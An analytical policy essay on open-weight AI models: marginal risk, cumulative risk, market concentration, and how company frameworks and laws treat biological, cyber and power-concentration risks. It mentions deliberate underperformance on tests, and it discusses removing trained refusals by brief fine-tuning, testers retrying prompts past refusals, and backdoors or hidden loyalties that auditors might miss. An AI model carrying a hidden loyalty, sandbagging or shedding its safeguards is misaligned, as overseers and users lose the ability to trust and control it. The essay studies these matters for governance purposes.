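The US government was able to cut off access to Mythos and Fable in June because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Chinese company Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 that same month, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can disable downloaded copies.

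Developers cannot recall model weights once they are published, which protects users against concentrated control but also protects attackers. Analysts use marginal risk analysis to estimate how much danger a published model adds, but they have no comparable method for estimating how much control a company or state gains when a developer refuses to publish.

### What a developer gives up

A developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban users when it runs a closed model itself, but not when other people run copies of an open-weight model on their own machines. The refusals trained into an open-weight model are also easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that researchers have defeated methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples was enough to do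 it. Most attackers wouldn't need the skill to do this themselves, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, since a model can't recover knowledge it never had. This probably suits biology more than cyber. A developer can exclude papers on dangerous viruses without making the model worse at unrelated tasks, but hacking uses much the same skills as ordinary programming. Even in biology, an attacker could give the model the missing papers.

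In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the most extreme form of this conflict, in which AI surpasses people at virtually all mental work and does what its owner wants. A single owner would have more power than anyone should be trusted with. Publishing the model would remove that danger, but any one of its many owners could then try to subjugate everyone else.

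### The steps of the method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps that anyone who warns about open models should follow. The first is to identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The second and third are to describe the risk that already exists without open models and the defences against it. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to that risk, and the fifth is to assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. The sixth is to state assumptions and uncertainties.

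In the paper's cyber example, the threat is that attackers use AI to search software for vulnerabilities. Attackers already had automatic tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools, add AI to their own, or pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between offence and defence.

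They noted that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet, and that lack of information might not be the main obstacle to biological misuse. The Hong trial later gave some support to that view. By contrast, they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked had left the analysis incomplete.

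The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on open weights in February 2024 and published its report in July. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

The 2024 conclusion about cyber may have been right for the models of that year, but its assumptions no longer look safe. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind closed ones, but the gap in cyber has since narrowed. Mythos Preview also showed that a model's hacking ability can jump within months, while the backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that many defenders can't make use of better tools quickly enough.

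In biology, the added risk of a new open-weight model depends heavily on what it is compared with. When OpenAI was preparing to publish gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. gpt-oss-120b added very little risk compared with those models, but it might have added a lot compared with a world in which every model of that ability had working filters.

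### Small increases that add up

The choice of comparison causes more problems when models are released one after another. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.2%, and a government allows any open release that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. Developers release one model a month for two years, and each raises the current risk by exactly a tenth.

| Release | Risk it adds, in percentage points | Total annual risk | Passes the 10% rule | Total stays below 0.5% |
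|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.02 | 0.22% | Yes | Yes |
| 5th | 0.03 | 0.32% | Yes | Yes |
| 10th | 0.05 | 0.52% | Yes | No |
| 24th | 0.18 | 1.97% | Yes | No |

Every release passes, yet the annual risk grows almost tenfold ($1.1^{24} \approx 9.8$). If the risk then stayed constant, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be 18%, compared with 2% at the initial risk level. A fixed ceiling of 0.5% on annual risk would have stopped the tenth release.

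The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small increases in risk from successive releases add up to a large one. It recommends that companies or regulators decide how much risk is tolerable before they measure what a release adds. It also notes that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. This is more plausible for cyber, because a repaired software flaw stays repaired when new models are released. Vaccines and early warning systems could similarly limit biological risk, but they take much longer to build.

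Measuring each release separately can understate risk even without a long sequence of releases. If two companies publish equally capable models on the same day, each can truthfully argue that its model adds no risk because the other is available anyway, even though the two releases together added all of the risk.

A US export rule from January 2025 also had a moving baseline. The rule, described in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, controlled exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

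Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up. But they would also allow lighter checks for open models well below the closed frontier, and that frontier keeps rising. A model a year behind the frontier in 2027 could do far more harm than one a year behind in 2025. Their scheme guards against this mainly through its "red lines", which are fixed descriptions of biological and cyber abilities that no released model should have.

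Once other developers' models have pushed total risk above a fixed ceiling, one company does little to improve safety by holding back its own. Marginal risk is therefore still the right measure for that company's decision, while a ceiling makes more sense for a government or an agreement that covers all developers.

### Measuring what a refusal adds

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model or the harms of not releasing it. To apply the same steps to concentrated control, an analyst would name a threat, such as a government cutting off a foreign hospital's access to AI, list the existing alternatives and legal protections, and estimate how much worse off the hospital would be if a developer kept its next model closed.

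Market share is the easiest thing to measure. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American businesses use through developers' servers. Its author works at Reflection, a company that supports open weights. The usual index of market concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. If the three had equal shares, they would contribute about 2,580 points to the index. If a new open model took ten percentage points of the market from them and many small companies ran it for customers, their contribution would fall to about 2,030. By this measure, keeping the model closed would add roughly 550 points of concentration compared with releasing it.

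The calculation depends on a guess about how many customers would switch, and the 2025 safety report lists the effect of open releases on market concentration as a key evidence gap. Market share also doesn't measure who controls the providers. Three rival providers in three countries would get the same score as three with the same market shares that all had to obey one president.

A more direct measure would be how much users lose if someone withdraws the best closed model. They would have to switch to the best open model, so the loss depends on how far behind it is. The same gap determines how long defenders have to prepare before attackers get a frontier model without safeguards. If open models are six months behind, defenders have about six months, and users who lose access are set back by about the same amount. Ending open releases would widen the gap, giving defenders more time but making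 users more dependent on closed models. Both effects can be measured in months, but nobody knows how many months of extra dependence are worth a month of extra preparation.

Refusals to publish can also add up, even when each one looks harmless. While five companies publish good models, it makes little difference if one stops. Once four have stopped, whether users have any fallback depends on the fifth. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes that because the effects of open models are hard to quantify, people tend to rely on whichever benefits or risks they already care about most.

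### The gap and who fills it

The best public measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models are for cyber. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who retried a task a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused it.

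AISI warns that the result doesn't show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview, since the models compared predate its leap in April. In a later joint test with a US government institute, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3, too, helped with attacks without refusing.

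None of these tests covers biology, and AISI says readers can't draw conclusions about other abilities from them. The gpt-oss result suggests that the biology gap was very small in 2025, at least on written tests. Closed models have improved since, and the companies' concern about expert-level help with new weapons applies mainly to the newest closed models.

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Western companies have since added some competition. The Next Web reported that France's Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, and Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's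 own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Chinese Communist Party's information controls are built into Chinese open-weight models and spread with them. Users can retrain a model to remove the controls they know about, but they may miss others.

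The Chinese government can also stop the supply of open-weight models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse by systems that write malicious software. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. The draft also exempts access through websites and apps, but it covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. Foreign users might therefore be able to use a future Chinese model online without being able to obtain its weights.

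The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses what this means for other countries in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* and describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) had already written in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that they expected China to release basic models freely, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones at home. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2, but a country that relies on it has no guarantee of a successor, and an old model becomes a worse substitute every month.

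### The case for wide release

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues for releasing strong cyber models widely because defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before anyone attacks it. Skilled attackers, he argues, have less to gain from AI because they could already break into almost any organisation without it. They also avoid closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse, and can retrain open ones to be better at hacking. Saxe therefore concludes that restricting closed models would mainly hurt defenders.

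Saxe accepts that stronger American open models would help some cyberattackers, but thinks dependence on China is much worse because it would concentrate control in a foreign state. If 80% of the AI work in democracies ran on Chinese models that could execute commands on companies' servers, Beijing would have indirect control over much of their infrastructure.

The comparison assumes that Beijing could use such models against the people who run them. Beijing can't change a downloaded copy, but a developer could have hidden a backdoor in it before release, and Davidson's work on secret loyalties suggests that auditors might miss one. Saxe's evidence that AI hasn't transformed cyberattacks is weaker because it comes mostly from attackers using models less capable than Mythos. It is therefore limited evidence of what would happen if everyone had a model that strong. Defenders outnumber attackers,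 but many defenders are schools and hospitals with nobody to install security patches.

Saxe doesn't apply the argument to biology, and most of it wouldn't carry over, because defenders there can't use the same model to make quick repairs.

### The case for holding back

That difference is the best reason to restrict some open releases. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if all went well. He wants governments to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doesn't want a ban on open weights, and calls harmless ones a public good. A developer can also gain from waiting, because it can't recall weights once it has published them. If tests show that the model is safe, the developer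 can publish it later and has lost only time.

In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues against acting early on open models. He predicts that small disasters will come before large ones, and that governments will then overreact and ban open models. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one. Alexander would therefore save political effort for dangers that give no warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

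Alexander concedes that bioterrorism may be too rare to provide the warning in time. Righetti's baseline is one completed attack every 130 years. If AI doubled that rate and the period between mild and extreme danger lasted two years, the chance of a warning attack in that time would be only about 3%. Cruder attacks, such as anthrax letters, are more common than attempts to start an epidemic, so the chance of some warning is higher. But even a clear warning would come too late for models already published, because a ban on new releases wouldn't stop people from using the copies they had downloaded.

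For cyber, delaying the release of a model's weights may be enough, because the reason to withhold them weakens as defenders repair their software. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that the company first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then gave other users access through its servers, and published the weights last. Staged release is a good compromise for cyber because it keeps the developer in control for a while, although nobody can withdraw the model once the weights are published. In biology, it helps only if the early tests are good enough to justify never publishing the weights.

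### Weights without computers

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It argues that open weights spread the gains from AI and avoid "single points of failure". The signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on. Customers who leave a closed developer for an open model may depend on these companies instead. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that open models were unlikely to make the markets for computing and specialised chips less concentrated.

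Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*. An operator would need at least fifteen chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model at one byte per parameter, or at least eight at half a byte. Most hospitals and town councils would have to rent the chips, often from one of a few large cloud companies. They would be better off than users of a closed model, because they could move the same model to another provider, but they would still need a provider.

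Tse and colleagues think this need for computing power also limits misuse of the largest models to well-resourced actors. That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker needs much less computing power than a country that wants to be independent. In AISI's network tests, a long attack attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models. Someone who wants advice on growing a virus needs only a series of conversations, while a health service would have to run the model for millions of patients every day. Publishing weights may therefore spread the ability to do harm more widely than it spreads power.

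The difference would be greater if AI did most AI research. A company that could run a million copies of a model would keep a thousandfold advantage over a university that could run a thousand, even if both had identical weights. Publishing the weights would end the company's exclusive access to the model, which is one of Davidson's conditions for a seizure of power, but not its advantage in computing. It also wouldn't stop a state from training a separate model in secret. Amodei calls authoritarian governments with superior AI his primary concern and misuse his secondary one. He considers open weights irrelevant to the first, and relies instead on limiting chip sales to China.

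Open weights might lead to more state control if, as Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, predicts, free models discourage private investment until governments have to provide AI themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* disputes this prediction, arguing that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Companies can earn money by running and adapting a model they give away, and Amazon's decision to publish Ergo suggests that at least some large companies still see a reason to invest.

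The industry letter also asks governments to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which would address a shortage that publishing weights does not fix. A public computing centre could let universities and small companies run strong models. It could cut off users who were planning an attack, but also users the government disliked, so its independence from the government would matter as much as its size.

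## Which risks company frameworks and laws count

Tse and colleagues propose fixed "red lines" for the biological and cyber abilities of open models. AI companies and governments have included similar lines in their rules, which set out what developers must test for and how they must respond. Nearly all of these rules cover biological and cyber misuse, but few do more than mention concentrated control.

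### What triggers action

Three leading companies publish voluntary frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

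| Document | Biology | Cyber | Concentrated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Named, tested, response required | No threshold of its own | Named as one reason for a threshold on automated research, but not tested directly |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Named, tested, response required | Named, tested, response required | Not named |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Named, tested, response required | Named, tested, response required | Not named |
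| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Named, tested, response required | Named, tested, response required | Named as a risk to consider, with no test or response unless the company decides it is systemic |
| California SB 53 | Named, but the company chooses its tests and response | Same, but only for attacks a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Not named |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds determine when it must have safeguards in place or halt development. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model at the "Critical" level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

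In August 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased Astra model might be at the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI wrote this rule, judges its own compliance and is now rewriting the framework, but the rule still delayed its work and cost it money. No finding about concentrated control would have triggered a similar response.

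A company may act on a risk even where the table shows a gap. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, for example, but the company withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. However, outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a rule it hasn't written.

The five documents are not independent judgements about which risks matter most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so the laws' lists of risks come partly from the companies. The laws have influenced the companies too. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, but a year later it covered harmful manipulation in a separate document on how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

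### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic comes closest to a trigger for concentrated control with its threshold for automated research. The threshold covers AI that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security or disrupt "the global balance of power". For now, Anthropic assesses this only for AI research.

Models meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress, to two years' progress in one, also meets it if automation plausibly explains much of the change and further acceleration looks likely. If more computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold improvement each year, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold improvement.

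Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. According to a document dated the previous day, Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold by itself, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.

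The threshold compares a company's pace with past progress, but concentrated control depends more on the company's lead over its rivals. If every developer doubled its pace, all of them could meet the threshold without any pulling ahead. A company that worked 50% faster while its rivals stayed at their old pace would gain six months on them every year without meeting the threshold.

Anthropic's planned response would still help against a power seizure. The company intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also intends to search for training that conflicts with Claude's published constitution, which might expose an attempt to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

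Anthropic recommends restricting even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust see their decision, but this process would work badly if the chief executive were the danger.

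Safeguards designed for biological misuse can reasonably leave out insiders, even though a few insiders could be the whole threat in a power seizure. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by one of its security standards. It argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of users, so the few employees able to steal a model added little to it.

Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. That makes leaks less likely, but it leaves fewer people who could notice a plot.

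### Amodei's proposal for four tests

In June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified third party would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

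Amodei would let officials block a model only over these four dangers, and would add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Officials couldn't block a model on the grounds that its owner had become too powerful.

That limit itself guards against concentrated control. If the law also let the government block models that threatened "the balance of power", a president could use it against a company that refused to help with mass surveillance. Any successful AI company has considerable power, so the accusation would be easy to make and no test could disprove it. The four technical grounds require the government to point to evidence of a specific danger. Another laboratory could repeat the test, and a court could ask whether the government had treated a competitor's model the same way.

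But this guard is far from complete, because every frontier model carries some cyber risk and an official who wanted a pretext could often find one. The White House restricted Fable and Mythos in June in response to a jailbreak, and a law limited to the four dangers might have allowed the restriction. The requirement for an outside assessment and the ban on favouritism would probably have protected Anthropic better than the list of dangers.

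The proposal also does not cover models that are dangerous mainly because of who controls them. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive might pass a test for loss of control, because it would do what the chief executive wanted. Blocking a release does little about a model that a company uses only internally. Amodei's November proposals for speed limits and outside evaluators working inside companies would address some of these risks. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar evaluators for the whole industry.

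Amodei wants to prevent abuse of power by the state mainly through civil liberties law. Autonomous weapons would be subject to courts, legislation and senior human officers instead of blindly following orders. Judges or a legal review panel might control an off switch. The government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country and could no longer buy people's data from private companies for mass analysis. Anyone facing government action, such as a shopkeeper in a tax dispute, would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI the government was using against them.

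His proposals for companies are less specific. He warns that companies can also capture a state, and mentions the East India Company and America's Gilded Age. Besides the tests, he suggests that AI companies adopt more separation of powers than ordinary businesses, as Anthropic has tried to do with its independent trust, but he doesn't propose making this compulsory. A critic like Karpf could fairly point out that he proposes firmer limits for the government than for companies like his own.

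### Rules in the model, and what outsiders can see

Companies address power more directly in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, forbids the model to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have historically needed, and to refuse such requests even from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether those seeking power use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly.

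The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. The policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June lists "democratization" first among its five principles. A company that adopts such a principle states what it wants, but not which finding would make it stop.

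Outsiders can read these documents and check the public models against them with tests like *PowerBench*. But Anthropic's constitution applies to its mainstream models, and the company has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Outsiders are least likely to be able to test models built for an army or an intelligence agency, which would matter most in a coup.

Even reviewers invited by a company can't always publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reviewers could publish their main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers can't check the reasoning for themselves.

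In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the research threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures, just below the required doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

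METR's review covered only automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Hidden loyalties seem to belong in this category, so an outside review of that claim would be especially useful for assessing the risk of a power seizure.

### Is measurement the problem?

One explanation for the imbalance is that companies write rules about what they can measure. OpenAI tracks a risk in its framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings. Biological and cyber risks suit this approach because a company can give a model a set of tasks, count the successes and compare the result with a threshold.

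Risks that companies already measure can then get even more attention. A company with a good biology test hires people to run it, improves it and reports the results, but has no results to report for dangers it can't test. Amodei describes a related problem with fixed lists in Anthropic's own policy, where requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list.

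But measurability doesn't fully explain which risks the frameworks count. OpenAI rated its models for persuasion under the first version of its framework, so it could at least partly measure that risk, yet it later dropped it. OpenAI also has a separate category for dangers it can't yet measure rigorously, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests, but that category doesn't include concentrated control either.

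Anthropic has also kept a research threshold that it admits is hard to define in practice. In February 2026, it said that concluding a model had not crossed an earlier version required judgements "more subjective than we would like", and it revised the definition in April and again in July. A company can therefore make a rule about a danger it measures badly if it thinks the danger is important enough.

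OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A bloodless coup might not qualify under either definition, even if everyone agreed on how to measure its harm. Anthropic's definition includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could include the loss of political freedom. Anthropic is also the only one of the three companies whose thresholds refer to the balance of power.

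### Rules against one's own power

A less flattering explanation, for which there is some evidence, is that companies and governments avoid writing rules that limit themselves. Anthropic presents controls on chief executives as a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of their own safety group. The EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover the automated army in Davidson's scenario.

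As a general claim, though, it is too strong. Governments do limit their own power, often after abuses or under political pressure. The same Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. The US Constitution limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army for domestic policing. Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to help the company itself gain power illegitimately, although the company could retrain the model.

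Companies can easily measure some facts about power, which helps distinguish the two explanations. A company can find out how many employees could change a model's training without a second person's approval, who uses versions with fewer refusals, and how many months its best internal model is ahead of the public one. None of the five documents uses any of these facts as a trigger for action on concentrated control, which is hard to explain by a lack of measurements.

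This doesn't prove that companies are acting out of self-interest. They developed these frameworks mainly to decide whether a model was safe to build and release, and Shah and colleagues argued openly that addressing structural risks requires institutions no developer can supply. If measurement is the main obstacle, researchers can help by building better tests, but if companies are protecting their own power, better tests will change little until someone outside the company can insist on them.

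### What a testable threshold might look like

The simplest threshold would be one on behaviour, such as a regulator requiring models to refuse, say, 95% of requests to help take power from a whole society. In the *PowerBench* tests, the average refusal rate for such requests was 41.3%. This rule would make casual misuse harder, but it would do little to stop a company or government that could retrain the model to comply.

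A test of the company's controls would be harder to evade. Trusted staff could secretly plant a harmless hidden loyalty in a copy of a model and see whether the auditors found it. If the auditors caught all 20 planted loyalties, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 successful trials in a row. Real plotters might also be more skilled than the testers, or have an auditor helping them.

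A third possible rule would apply when a company's best internal model is more than six months ahead of anything outsiders can use. The company might then have to give evaluators access to it and tell legislators what it can do. The rule should require inspection rather than release, because a release requirement would push companies to publish models that could help with a biological attack. That would reduce concentrated control but increase the risk of misuse.

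The six-month threshold is arbitrary, and a lead in programming may be a poor guide to a lead in weapons design. But Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of research speed, is also partly arbitrary, and companies still find such a threshold useful because it forces them to make a decision.

### Competition law and constitutional law

The best argument against any such threshold is that the power someone gains from a model depends on the institutions around them. The same system could make one company dominant in a country with weak courts and have little effect in a country with strong ones. Constitutional law deals directly with who may give orders and who can overrule them, and competition law with how companies gain and use market power. Both apply to all technologies, and neither requires a safety agency to decide which companies or politicians are too powerful.

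Competition law already has numerical thresholds. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the index of such a market by more than 100 points. If the three largest providers of AI to American businesses had equal shares, their shares alone would put the market above 1,800. But the presumption applies only to mergers, and an AI developer might pull ahead by building a better product, which American law generally allows even if the company becomes a monopoly.

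Competition cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. That took nearly five years, longer than the four-year window in which Davidson expects most of the danger of a coup. Competition law is therefore better suited to gradual concentration than to a sudden seizure of power.

Constitutional law can work faster, because a judge can suspend an unlawful order within days. But it mainly limits governments, and it depends on people obeying the courts. Amodei's rule for autonomous weapons is meant to keep court orders effective when machines replace soldiers. Before buying such weapons, an army could test whether they stop when an authenticated court order conflicts with a commander's. This test would be directly relevant to concentrated control, though it would be part of military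 procurement rather than a chatbot's release.

Courts and competition authorities also need facts that AI companies have good reasons to keep secret. Anthropic plans to keep logs that could show who changed a model and who used its least restricted version. These logs would be a much more useful check on the company if a court could order it to hand them over.

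## What the cases share: problems of comparison and methods for them

Governments and companies struggle to set a threshold for concentrated control partly because nobody agrees on how to measure it. The same disagreement makes it hard to compare with biological and cyber misuse, and several other problems recur across the cases. People who study terrorism, floods and product safety met most of these problems decades ago, and some of their methods also work for AI.

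### Unlike harms

A pandemic kills people, a cyberattack mostly costs money, and a coup takes away people's say in how they are governed. Economists can convert deaths into money, but elections have no comparable price. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes how US agencies value deaths. If people will pay at most $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, an agency values each death it expects to prevent at $9 million. At that price, a million deaths amount to $9 trillion, 90 times the $100 billion loss that the Delphi study put at the same level.

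Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, points out that people who call a benefit unquantifiable can mean different things. They may lack facts, such as how long an AI-backed dictatorship would last. They may have the facts but distrust the method for putting a dollar value on them. For example, people in wheelchairs might be willing to pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help, but the access could improve their lives by far more than that sum suggests. Or they may think dignity and money are different kinds of good, so no amount of money is equivalent to dignity.

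More research can supply missing facts, but it can't determine how many deaths are as bad as lock-in. In the Delphi study, different answers to that question were enough to reverse the order of the two risks.

### Unlike horizons

The epidemic forecasts were annual, the Delphi panel looked five years ahead, and Davidson's coup estimate covered thirty years. Converting between periods is easy if the hazard is constant. An annual hazard of 1% gives a 4.9% chance over five years ($1 - 0.99^5$) and 39.5% over fifty years ($1 - 0.99^{50}$).

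A power seizure may be possible only in a short window, as Davidson expects. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance every year, while a seizure has a 5% chance in each of years six to nine and no chance in any other year.

| Horizon | Chance of an attack | Chance of a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 0% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| 50 years | 39.5% | 18.5% |

The more likely danger changes twice, although the assumptions stay the same. These probabilities also leave out how long the harm lasts. An epidemic does most of its damage within a few years. A ruler who takes power in year eight and never leaves would rule for about two years of a ten-year forecast but about 42 years of a fifty-year forecast.

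The window also affects what is worth funding. In this example, better safeguards against a seizure of power are useless if they arrive in year ten, while a vaccine factory that opens that year could still be used for decades.

The UK Government assesses chronic and acute risks separately. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks, including AI, while the National Risk Register covers the most serious acute ones. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5% to 25%. The minister Dan Jarvis confirmed in a February 2026 written answer, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, that the government treats the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. Separate lists make it harder to confuse a sudden emergency with a slow change, but the Treasury still has to pay for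 both from one budget.

### Unequal evidence

Researchers have run a trial on biological uplift and counted software flaws, while estimates of concentrated control rest mainly on arguments. US homeland security officials have faced a similar gap between the evidence on natural disasters and on terrorism. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were near the state of the art because they drew on extensive data and analysts had checked them against real events. The department's terrorism models had no such support. Its model of biological attacks needed far more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of bioterrorism could justify, and an earlier review had advised against basing any decisions on it.

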